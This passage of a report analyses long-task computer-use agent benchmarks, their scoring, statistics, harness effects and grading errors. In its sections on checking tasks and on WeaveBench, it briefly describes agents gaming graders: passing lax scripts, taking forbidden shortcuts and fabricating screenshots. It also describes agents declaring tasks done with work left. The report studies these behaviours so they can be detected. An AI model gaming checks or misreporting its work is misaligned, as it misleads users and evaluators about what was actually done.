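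A single mistake can also cause several checkpoints to fail. An agent that misreads one rule about allowances may fill in several fields incorrectly, so a score of 0.76 doesn't mean that it got 24% of its decisions wrong.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores progress in sequence by dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, each depending on earlier ones. Language models judge whether the agent achieved each subgoal. This can show where a run went wrong, but it also makes the score depend on the models' judgement.

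OSWorld 2.0 limits its dependence on model judgement, which decides 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. XLANG Lab uses it for questions a script handles badly, such as whether an email suits its recipient, and gives the model a checklist of yes-or-no items. Before accepting a checklist, the lab tests it on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar.

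Claude Sonnet 4.6 also does this judging. In a test on three saved states from each of 20 tasks, it agreed with human labels for 98.5% of the checkpoints, while GPT-5.4, at two settings, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed for 93% to 95%. Small error rates add up under the strict measure. If a task has three such checkpoints and errors are independent, all three verdicts are right about 96% of the time. XLANG Lab also evaluated Sonnet 4.6 as an agent, so the model graded its own work on these checkpoints.

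### Preventing unearned credit and false fails

Each finished task goes through three stages of checking. First, a coding agent writes automatic tests that run the scoring program on the expected solutions. Two people then independently do the whole task and check that the instruction contains enough information, that the checkpoints cover the main work, and that their weights are sensible. Finally, several of the strongest available agents attempt the task. Their runs reveal solutions the task's author had not considered, some of which are legitimate.

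During these stages, XLANG Lab looks for ways an agent could get credit it hasn't earned. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the script checks only the places along the way, an agent could pass by submitting a driving route. People look for such gaps by hand and in the recorded runs, and a coding agent writes tests that try to cheat the scoring program. The lab also looks for correct solutions that lose points, perhaps because a script penalizes harmless formatting.

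A more tolerant check may also pass wrong answers, as with the 2025 repairs to OSWorld. When the range of valid answers is limited, XLANG Lab allows approximate matches or has a model judge the answer. Otherwise, it narrows the instruction or drops the task. Narrowing or dropping tasks makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also removes some of the vagueness of real users' requests.

Some faults remained. In the visa task, the agent asked for the missing evidence, checked it and submitted the application, but lost points because the scoring program mishandled an equivalent form of a value. The search for loopholes is also limited, because test runs mostly expose the tricks that current agents use, and later agents may find others. XLANG Lab observed shortcuts and harmful side effects in its evaluation runs, and it reports side effects separately from the score.

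### Other ways to test long work

OSWorld 2.0 contains a little of everything: dialogue, personal records, specialist software and code. Several other benchmarks from 2026 concentrate on one of these.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dialogue during professional work. Its 538 tasks use 11 applications, including the 3D program Blender and the video editor Kdenlive. Of the tasks, 386 have a fixed instruction and fall into three levels: a single operation, two to four dependent operations, or a realistic project that takes more than 50 steps. Only the realistic projects resemble OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The designers of both benchmarks avoided projects that merely chain simple operations.

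The other 152 tasks are divided into stages, and a language model plays the user. Each stage has a prepared message from the user and a condition for sending it: the agent asks a question, has taken a set number of steps, or says it has finished. Because these are fixed, every agent gets the same requests in the same order, but not necessarily at the same point in the work. After a set number of steps, a fast agent may have completed the part that the user wants to change, while a slow one may not have started it.

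A script then checks the final state of the desktop and marks the task as passed or failed, so an agent that correctly guesses what the user wants scores as well as one that asks. The best agents completed 33.8% of the fixed tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones, and Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked for clarification. They also tested Kimi-K2.6 repeatedly on a subset of the fixed tasks. It completed 28.7% of them in a single attempt and 45.6% at least once in six attempts.

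*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can use the records that build up on a person's computer. The computer belongs to a fictional character, Michael Scott, the office manager in the television comedy *The Office*. His records include 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food deliveries, spread over 17 imitation websites. One trip to Philadelphia left a room booking, two card charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes and messages to friends. The sites are linked, so ordering food during a run adds a charge to the bank account.

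The 184 tasks come from requests people had posted in the online community of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one task, Michael asks what he usually tips for food delivery. The answer isn't in any record, so the agent has to work it out from his past orders. Michael is a famous character, which made it easier to generate a large, coherent history. An agent that knows the programme he comes from might also find it easier to guess who somebody is, although the transactions are invented.

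Each task has between 3 and 13 criteria. A small Gemini model judges them one at a time, after receiving all the agent's actions and screenshots. Jang and colleagues required every criterion to be checkable from a screenshot. This works for actions in the graphical interface, but the agents could also run shell commands, whose effects may never appear on the screen. The team relied on an earlier comparison of this judging method with human verdicts, made for a benchmark of web tasks.

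Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion on 55.4% of the tasks. Its success rate fell from 66% on tasks with one application to 36% on those with seven or more. These tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 46 steps on them, compared with 253 on OSWorld 2.0, partly because runs were limited to 100 turns rather than OSWorld 2.0's 500 steps.

The original OSWorld showed that many desktop tasks need little use of the graphical interface. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes only tasks that need both the interface and the command line. In one, the agent must spot a burst of server errors on a dashboard, correct a configuration file and return to the dashboard to see whether the errors have stopped. Most of the 114 tasks are based on public material such as bug reports and accounts of past outages. In the best runs, agents made a median of 76 tool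 calls and switched between the interface and the command line 16 times.

To test whether the tasks need both the command line and the graphical interface, Li and colleagues removed each in turn. Agents with only the command line passed at most 3.5% of tasks, and agents with only the graphical interface at most 1.8%, while the best agent with both passed 35.1% under the same harness. The graphical-interface result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those runs failed when screenshots filled the model's context before the task ended. The agents might have got further with a harness that discarded old screenshots.

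A judging agent scores each run by inspecting its files, screenshots and logs. It gives one score for the required results and eight ratings for matters such as tool use, efficiency and whether the evidence is genuine. The task's score is the lower of the result score and the average of the eight ratings, and 0.8 or more is a pass. An agent with an average rating of 0.9 and a result score of 0.7 gets 0.7 and fails, so careful work can't make up for a poor result. If the judge finds strong evidence of a forbidden shortcut, such as a fabricated screenshot, the score is zero. According to *LongHorizon-Harness*, the judge is Claude Opus 4.7, which also leads the benchmark.

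*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers far more occupations than the others. More than 250 experts helped create over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, all with results that a grader can verify. Agents fully passed the hardest tasks less than 1% of the time on average. The benchmark is only partly a test of computer use, since XLANG Lab counted graphical software as the main tool in just 34% of the public tasks. The rest relied more on commands, code or web access.

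| Benchmark | Tasks | What decides the verdict | When a task counts as done |
|---|---:|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | scripts, plus a model for 11.5% of the score | every checkpoint met |
| DeskCraft | 538 | scripts | final state passes |
| MyPCBench | 184 | a model reading screenshots and actions | every criterion met |
| WeaveBench | 114 | a model inspecting files, screenshots and logs | score of 0.8 or more |
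| Agents' Last Exam | over 1,000 | checks on a verifiable result | full pass |

Completion rates are not directly comparable across these benchmarks because the number of conditions per task differs, as the last column shows. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each condition, independently, would complete 70% of tasks with seven conditions but only 25% of tasks with 27. In practice, conditions tend to fail together, which makes this gap smaller but does not eliminate it.

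### Realism, reproducibility and cost

Live websites are the most realistic setting, but tasks that depend on them can break. In an audit of how benchmarks mis-score agents, Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web. In five of those runs, the task itself was broken. One agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on the next.

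Websites hosted by a benchmark's makers stay the same, but somebody has to build them. Jang and colleagues had a coding agent write all 17 of their sites and draft the scoring criteria, which must have saved a lot of work. At least two authors still reviewed every task, and reviewers ran each one from start to finish. Imitation sites also leave out some of the difficulties of real ones. For example, the simulated user, Michael Scott, is already logged in everywhere, so an agent never has to deal with a forgotten password or a security code. XLANG Lab acknowledges that agents may eventually learn to exploit quirks of its sites that no real site shares.

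Publishing a benchmark lets other people check it, but it also lets an agent look up the answers, a risk Epoch AI raised about the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab has released the new tasks, websites and recorded runs, and its agents can search the open web. The risk matters most for tasks like the FreeCAD bracket, where the scoring program compares the agent's model with a hidden reference. Adding tasks over time, as *Agents' Last Exam* does, reduces the risk, but then scores from June and December may come from different tests. XLANG Lab issues its corrections as numbered releases, each with set versions of the tasks, websites, code and machine images, so scores are comparable only within a release.

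Long tasks are also expensive to run. Running Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions per step cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through all 108. It would cost about $39,000 to run five passes, which would give a rough idea of how consistently the model completes each task.

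## What agents score on long tasks, and how precise the scores are

Claude Opus 4.8 did best among the first agents that XLANG Lab tested on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, completing 20.6% of them with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Both models score around 80% on the short tasks of the original OSWorld. Later models have roughly doubled the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark has too few tasks to distinguish agents whose scores differ by a few points, and changing the harness, the step limit or the version of the tasks can shift a score by more than that.

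### First results and later ones

The main results in *OSWorld 2.0* come from one run per configuration, each limited to 500 steps. Output tokens are the word fragments a model writes, including its reasoning.

| Model | Actions per step | Complete | Partial | Cost per task | Steps per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | 103 | 224,000 |
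| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | 161 | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | 95 | 37,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 | 191 | 260,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 | 318 | 151,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | 253 | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | 327 | 71,000 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 | 179 | 63,000 |
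| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 | 174 | 29,000 |

Higher scores cost more. Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and its completion rate was less than eight percentage points higher. Dividing the cost per task by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $52 for MiniMax M3. MiniMax M3 is the cheapest on this measure, but its user would have to look through more than twenty results, on average, to find a finished one.

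Newer models do much better. The table below combines results from Steel, which tracks published agent scores, with Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, as of early December 2026. Snorkel AI and Simular helped build the benchmark.

| Agent | Who ran it | Complete | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | maximum effort |
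| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | not given | 70.6% | average of five runs |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | offline subset of tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 70.5% | offline subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not given | 69.2% | offline subset, best of three runs |
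| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% | maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own harness |

Opus 5 appears three times, with partial scores from 68.3% to 77.7%. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't explain why its two Opus 5 rows differ. The higher completion rate of the two, 44.33% before rounding, can't come from a single run scored on all 108 tasks, because 47 completed tasks would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%. It equals 43 out of 97, so eleven tasks may have had no score. If those eleven counted as failures, the rate would be 39.8%. XLANG Lab's 20.6% for Opus 4.8 likewise matches 22 tasks out of 107.

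### Why the two scores differ so much

Opus 4.8 completed one in five tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If each task had 27 independent checkpoints, an agent with a 95% chance of passing each one would complete a quarter of the tasks, while an agent with a 54.8% chance would complete 0.548²⁷ of them, or about one in eleven million. Opus 4.8's passes must therefore cluster, so that it meets every checkpoint on some tasks and few on others.

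One cause is that some tasks suit an agent better than others. Another is that a single mistake can make the agent fail several checkpoints.

The two scores together also show how far an agent got on the tasks it didn't finish. Let C be the complete success rate and P the partial score. Completed tasks contribute C to the average, so the unfinished ones average:

(P − C) / (1 − C)

On the tasks they didn't finish, Opus 4.8 averaged 43% ((0.548 − 0.206)/0.794), GPT-5.5 averaged 42%, and Fable 5.1 averaged 62%. Fable 5.1, the newer model, also finishes more tasks, though the changes to its tasks and grading may account for some of its lead.

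The complete success rate is the right figure for someone who wants to hand over a task and not check the result. In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, an agent scored 0.35 on the FreeCAD bracket for a part that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry, which makes it useless to anyone who has to manufacture it. The expense claim that scored 0.76 might be more useful, because a person could correct the allowance and add the missing images. But they would first have to find those errors, and the score doesn't show what they are.

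Partial scores are better than completion rates for comparing agents that complete almost nothing, and for showing a developer whether a change helped. Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.3% of the tasks with medium reasoning effort and 8.3% with maximum effort, a difference of one task, while its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%. The extra reasoning probably helped, even though the completion rate didn't improve.

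Sai's 73% on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial score, and its complete success rate was 28.25%. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, misread the 73% as meaning that about three-quarters of the tasks "could be handled without human intervention". The order of agents can also differ between the two scores. For example, Sai is ahead of Meta's run of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but behind it on complete success.

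How progress scores compare with final-state scores depends on how a benchmark defines progress. Dong reports a score of 75.7% for Opus 5 on OSWorld-Pro, which scores subgoals in sequence. That is lower than the model's 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which scores final states.

### How much 108 tasks can show

Suppose the 108 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar work. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is:

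√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for Opus 4.8 is √(0.206 × 0.794/108), or 3.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so its success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be from 13% to 28%. The margin for GPT-5.5 is about 6 points. The gap between the two models is 7.6 points, but its margin would be nearly 10 if the results were independent, so on this calculation the two models could be equally good.

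Annotators chose the 108 tasks deliberately, so the tasks aren't a random sample of office work, and no margin of error corrects for that. The uncertainty from sampling tasks doesn't matter to a reader who cares only about these 108. Even then, scores can vary by chance from run to run, and measuring that variation takes more than one run.

A paired comparison makes better use of the same data. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the tasks that both completed or both failed reveal nothing about which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the first model completed and c the number that only the second completed. The standard error of the difference in success rates is then:

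√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If Opus 4.8 completes 22 of 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 completes 14, the strength of the evidence that Opus 4.8 is better depends on how many tasks both models completed. If Opus 4.8 completed all 14 of the tasks that GPT-5.5 did, plus 8 more, the margin on the difference shrinks to about 5 points, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the models had only 4 completed tasks in common, Opus 4.8 alone would have completed 18 and GPT-5.5 alone 10. The margin would then be 9.5 points, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires results for individual tasks. XLANG Lab has released its recorded runs, but most companies publish only totals.

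In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 with batched actions and GPT-5.5 have almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 completes 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completes 13.0%. XLANG Lab concludes that the Claude models' real advantage is in turning progress into finished work. That may be true, but this pair is weak evidence for it, because the difference in completion is only five or six tasks from one run of each model.

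The improvement since June is much clearer. Fable 5.1's completion rate is 21 points higher than Opus 4.8's, with a margin of error of about 12 points even without pairing the results by task, although the modified tasks make the comparison imperfect. Small leads among the newest models mean little, since Sai, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's average for Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon all have partial scores between 69% and 73%. The sampling margin for a partial score near 70% can be as large as 9 points, though it is probably somewhat smaller because many tasks earn intermediate scores.

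### Long tasks, and tasks that people find easy

XLANG Lab also grouped the tasks by how long a skilled person would need. The table below, from *OSWorld 2.0*, shows the share of each group that each of four models completed.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
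| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks. An agent that completed 13% of such tasks on average, which is GPT-5.5's rate over the whole benchmark, would fail all 17 about 9% of the time. The other three models' zeros add less evidence than they seem to, because all four models attempted the same tasks and a faulty or very strict check would have failed every model.

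Combining the length groups gives firmer evidence that GPT-5.5 does worse on longer tasks. It completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and 1 of the 38 longer ones. If length made no difference, the chance of so few successes on the longer tasks would be about 1%.

GPT-5.5 completed fewer of the long tasks, but the reason is less certain. XLANG Lab attributes this to agents losing track of information and accumulating errors. However, partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so agents still got much of the work right. Longer tasks may also have more conditions to meet, in which case an agent that was equally careful throughout would complete fewer of them.

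The time a person needs is a poor guide to which short tasks an agent can do. XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 0.7. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 11.1% were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average score below 0.3. The published percentages fit a benchmark with 9 tasks that are easy for people, 61 medium and 38 hard, so 11.1% is one task out of nine. Nine tasks are too few to estimate a rate, and the thresholds are arbitrary.

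In a hotel booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page and covers what the agent needs. A person can close it easily, but the agent works out where to click from a screenshot, and by then the close button has moved. Even a model that reads the page perfectly can still miss because of the delay between looking and acting. XLANG Lab contrasts this with research on software tasks by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which found that agents' success depended mainly on how long a task takes a person.

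### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evidence on how consistent agents are comes mostly from the original OSWorld, where tasks are short and repeated runs are cheaper.

OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, a small open model, completed 20.1% of OSWorld's tasks in one run and 38.6% at least once in 16 runs, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Its temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero, but small differences in the environment, such as the date on the machine, still led it to act differently from run to run. Asked to reopen a closed browser tab, the agent sometimes used a keyboard shortcut and sometimes searched through the history menu, which takes many more steps. In other runs it changed the right setting but didn't click "Save".

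The rise to 38.6% is large, but the agent still failed 61% of the tasks in all 16 runs. If it had had the same 20.1% chance of completing every task, it would have completed about 97% of them at least once. This suggests that it failed quite consistently on the tasks it couldn't do, though it was also unreliable on much of the rest.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained RoTS-32B to recover from its own mistakes, and report the stricter measure for it in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. The model completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks on average, but only 33.8% in all four of its runs. That second figure would have been 5% if every task had the same chance of success, and 47.4% if each task either always succeeded or always failed. When one run succeeded on a task, the other three also succeeded 71% of the time (33.8/47.4).

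Success in all n runs is the more useful measure for someone who wants an agent to file a claim every month. Success in at least one of n runs shows what an agent might achieve with a reliable judge to pick out the good attempt and a way to undo the bad ones. A benchmark restores the machine before each run, but a user who lets an agent try an expense claim 16 times may end up with 16 claims.

Repeated runs are still rare on OSWorld 2.0, no doubt partly because of the cost. Steel notes that Anthropic's score for Opus 5 is an average over five runs, while Google's for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. That would be 1 to 2 points with the standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.2 points found on the original OSWorld. The difference is probably larger on OSWorld 2.0 because it has less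 than a third as many tasks. Google's score is therefore probably slightly too high to compare directly with Anthropic's.

### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* divides a long task among three copies of the same model. A manager keeps a written record of completed work and chooses the next piece, but has no access to the machine. An executor does that piece without seeing the history of earlier rounds. An auditor then inspects the machine without changing anything, and work is recorded as completed only if the auditor confirms it. The cycle repeats up to 25 times.

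WeaveBench has 114 tasks that need both the graphical interface and the command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of them when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and 80.7% when it ran with the three-part cycle built around Claude Code. The difference is 33 tasks, far too many to be explained by sampling error, and both versions had the same permissions on the machine. The version with the cycle also used 2.3 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than organising it better.

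The official WeaveBench results, which *LongHorizon-Harness* reproduces, include two models in four harnesses:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% | 35.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's software and worst in its competitor's. Opus 4.7 looks nearly three times as good as the other model when both are tested in Claude Code, and the reverse appears true in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

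Qwen also scored higher than Opus 4.7 in plain Claude Code (51.8% against 41.2%), although it is much weaker than Opus on OSWorld 2.0. This may be because the Qwen runs had full administrator rights on the machine, while the official runs had an ordinary user account.

On OSWorld 2.0, *LongHorizon-Harness* raised Qwen's completions from three tasks to nine and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%, with 3.6 times as many output tokens. On 34 of the tasks, Opus 4.7's completions rose from seven to twelve. WeaveBench also showed gains, but the OSWorld 2.0 gains involve few tasks and may be partly due to the new harness's access to shell commands.

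*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reports a similar effect on short tasks. Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified with Anthropic's agent and 93.5% with the openJiuwen harness, in one run each. The openJiuwen team also switched off parts of the harness, again with one run per test. Without the harness's reminders and progress tracking, the agent scored 5 to 7 points lower on tasks that use several applications.

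The team also tested the agent without one part of the harness, a read-only pass that checks the machine and loads written advice about the software before the agent acts. The agent failed three more tasks out of 50. In one of them it had to copy files from "the current directory", and the advice would have explained that this meant the folder open in the terminal. Such advice would help a newcomer, but it can also reflect what a particular benchmark's scripts expect. The team wrote most of the agent's general working rules in response to failures it had observed. If those failures came from OSWorld tasks, part of the ten-point gain might not carry over to other work.

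One way to isolate the model is to run every model in the same harness. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 27 models on 191 tasks involving documents, images and data, though not a graphical desktop. It also counted the tool calls that produced evidence the agent needed and didn't already have. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both gave the right answer, and each took two steps that brought new evidence, but Sol took three steps in total and DeepSeek took fifteen. The two runs would count equally toward a success rate. A shared harness makes such comparisons possible, but the WeaveBench results suggest that no single harness suits every model equally well.

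### Step limits and running time

A step limit can also decide which model appears to be ahead. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores under three limits:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| Navigator n2 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

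GPT-5.5 scores more than twice as high as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps and nearly the same at 500. This is partly because GPT-5.5 could send several actions per step, while Opus 4.7 sent one in these runs. The models also stopped for different reasons. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, running out of steps or time substantially limited 26 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs and only one of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often stopped with important work left to do, so a higher limit couldn't help it. GPT-5.5 itself classified the runs, and people then checked its labels.

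A short limit measures how much an agent can do quickly, and a long one measures what it can do if the user will wait. OpenAI reports time directly for its own models. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times come from simulated latency, so a user's actual wait may differ.

### What a report needs to disclose

Two scores are comparable only if the reports behind them make the following clear:

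- **The tasks.** The June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 have different tasks and grading, and some companies run only the offline subset. A report should also give the number of tasks that received a score and explain what happened to the rest.
- **Both scores.** OpenAI and Google published only partial scores for their newest models in the table of later results, so nobody can tell from those how many tasks the agents finished.
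- **The runs.** How many were there, and is the figure an average or the best of them? Results for each task would allow paired comparisons.
- **The model and its harness**, including the reasoning effort, the tools, the permissions on the machine, and anything the developer wrote after seeing the agent fail.
- **The step limit and what counts as a step**, because some teams leave out shell commands.
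- **The grader.** Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to judge the checkpoints that need a model, whereas XLANG Lab used Sonnet 4.6.
- **Cost and time per task**, and who carried out the test.

Some trackers already record much of this. Epoch AI records the reasoning setting, tool setting, step limit and estimated cost of each run on OSWorld 2.0. For the original OSWorld, Yutori lists the step limit, the number of runs, their standard deviation, and whether the agent had extra tools or several attempts. Readers need the number of runs to interpret the standard deviation, which is 0.0 for Claude Fable 5 because there was only one run.

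## Wrong verdicts, shortcuts and side effects

A margin of error accounts for chance in which tasks a benchmark includes, but not for wrong verdicts. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. They didn't check any runs scored as successes. The evidence on successes is mostly individual runs in which an agent passed the scripted checks but used a method or caused damage that the user might not accept.

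### An audit of 150 failed runs

The sample has 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web-task benchmarks. Dong and colleagues took the OSWorld runs from the public records of three agents and spread their selection across applications.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately read each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots and assigned the run to one of four classes. They classed a run as a genuine failure if the agent hadn't done the task, a false fail if the agent had done the task but the benchmark rejected the result, a broken task if nobody could have completed it as it was set up, and unclear if the run's record didn't show which of these applied. For genuine failures, the models also chose a cause.

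The models disagreed about the class or the cause of 74 runs. Two groups of people reviewed these runs, plus 30 on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. When the groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
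|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

For OSWorld, 10 of the 57 verdicts were wrong (17.5%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 29%). The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. No wrong verdicts were found for WorkArena, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

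In all eight of OSWorld's false fails, the agent found a valid solution that the script didn't recognise. These runs used the version of the benchmark that XLANG Lab had already repaired.

OSWorld's two broken runs came from a task about the computer's battery percentage. Linux lists batteries in a system folder, which was empty on the benchmark's virtual machine. An agent that correctly concluded there was no battery would also have failed, unless the task's author had marked the task as impossible.

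The 15.3% figure depends on who decides what counts as doing the task. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every disagreement between the models. Both models also detected fewer false fails without screenshots, with GPT-5.5 dropping from 14 to 8 and Claude from 10 to 6.

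### Why the agents failed

Dong and colleagues gave each of the 122 genuine failures one cause, the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| Stage | What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Planning | repeated a plan that wasn't working | 20 |
| | broke a requirement of the task | 18 |
| | relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Carrying out | chose the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
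| | misused a tool | 6 |
| | lost information from an earlier step | 2 |
| Checking | repeated an action that had no effect | 36 |
| | stopped too early | 8 |
| | missed or bungled a check | 4 |
| Other or ambiguous | | 14 |

Of the failures, 39% come from checking, 35% from planning and 14% from execution. In one WorkArena run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

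The split between planning and checking is less firm than it looks in the table. The two largest rows both describe an agent repeating itself and differ only in whether the agent had a workable plan. The two models agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.41). An agent that keeps clicking just beside a button is also repeating an action that has no effect, so some of the 36 runs may actually be cases of misplaced clicks.

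About 60% of the genuine failures came from web tasks, in runs that other researchers had published in 2025, so the breakdown may not describe current desktop agents well. Stopping early seems to matter much more on longer tasks. In the behaviour labels published with *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 stopped or declared the task done with important work left in 90 of its 108 runs, and got stuck in repeated attempts to recover in 61. A run could have more than one of these labels, but the audit allowed only one cause per run, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

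### Correcting a score for false fails

Suppose an agent has a reported success rate of 80% on OSWorld. If 14% of the remaining 20% are false failures (8 of 57), the corrected rate is 82.8%, which is 2.8 points higher. Because the sample is small, the share of false failures could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%, which would put the corrected rate between 81.5% and 85.1%.

This correction covers only one kind of error. Let r be the reported success rate, f the share of failures that are false and g the share of passes that are false. Then:

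true success rate = r + (1 − r)f − rg

The audit measured f but could not measure g. An agent that scores 80% has four times as many passes as failures, so even a small g has a large effect. If 3.5% of its passes were false, correcting for them would remove 2.8 points and bring the true rate back to 80%. Some OSWorld scripts are certainly too lax. Epoch AI gives the example of one that passes a spreadsheet at an unreadable zoom level. So it isn't clear whether OSWorld scores are too low or too high overall.

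The share of failures that are false should also grow as agents improve. An agent that rarely does a task correctly gives the script few chances to reject correct work. Take a script that wrongly fails 5% of correct runs and never passes an incorrect one:

| True success rate | Reported rate | Share of failures that are false |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 28.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 80% | 76% | 17% |
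| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

The audit's 14% therefore applies only to agents about as good as the three it sampled. If those agents scored well below 80%, the correction to 82.8% is too small.

The last row of the table shows the benchmark's ceiling. A perfect agent would score only 95%, because the script would wrongly mark the other 5% as failures.

Agents can score above the ceiling that invalid tasks seem to set. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks are invalid, which would suggest a ceiling near 90% if every fault hurt the agent, but the openJiuwen agent has scored 93.5%. Some faults help agents, and a script that rejects one correct answer usually accepts another, so developers who have seen many failures can steer their agent towards the accepted one. A score above the expected ceiling therefore doesn't prove that the verdicts are sound.

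Agents are much further from the ceiling on OSWorld 2.0, but a run must pass every checkpoint (27 on average) to count as complete. If each checkpoint independently had a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing, about 13% of perfect runs would count as incomplete.

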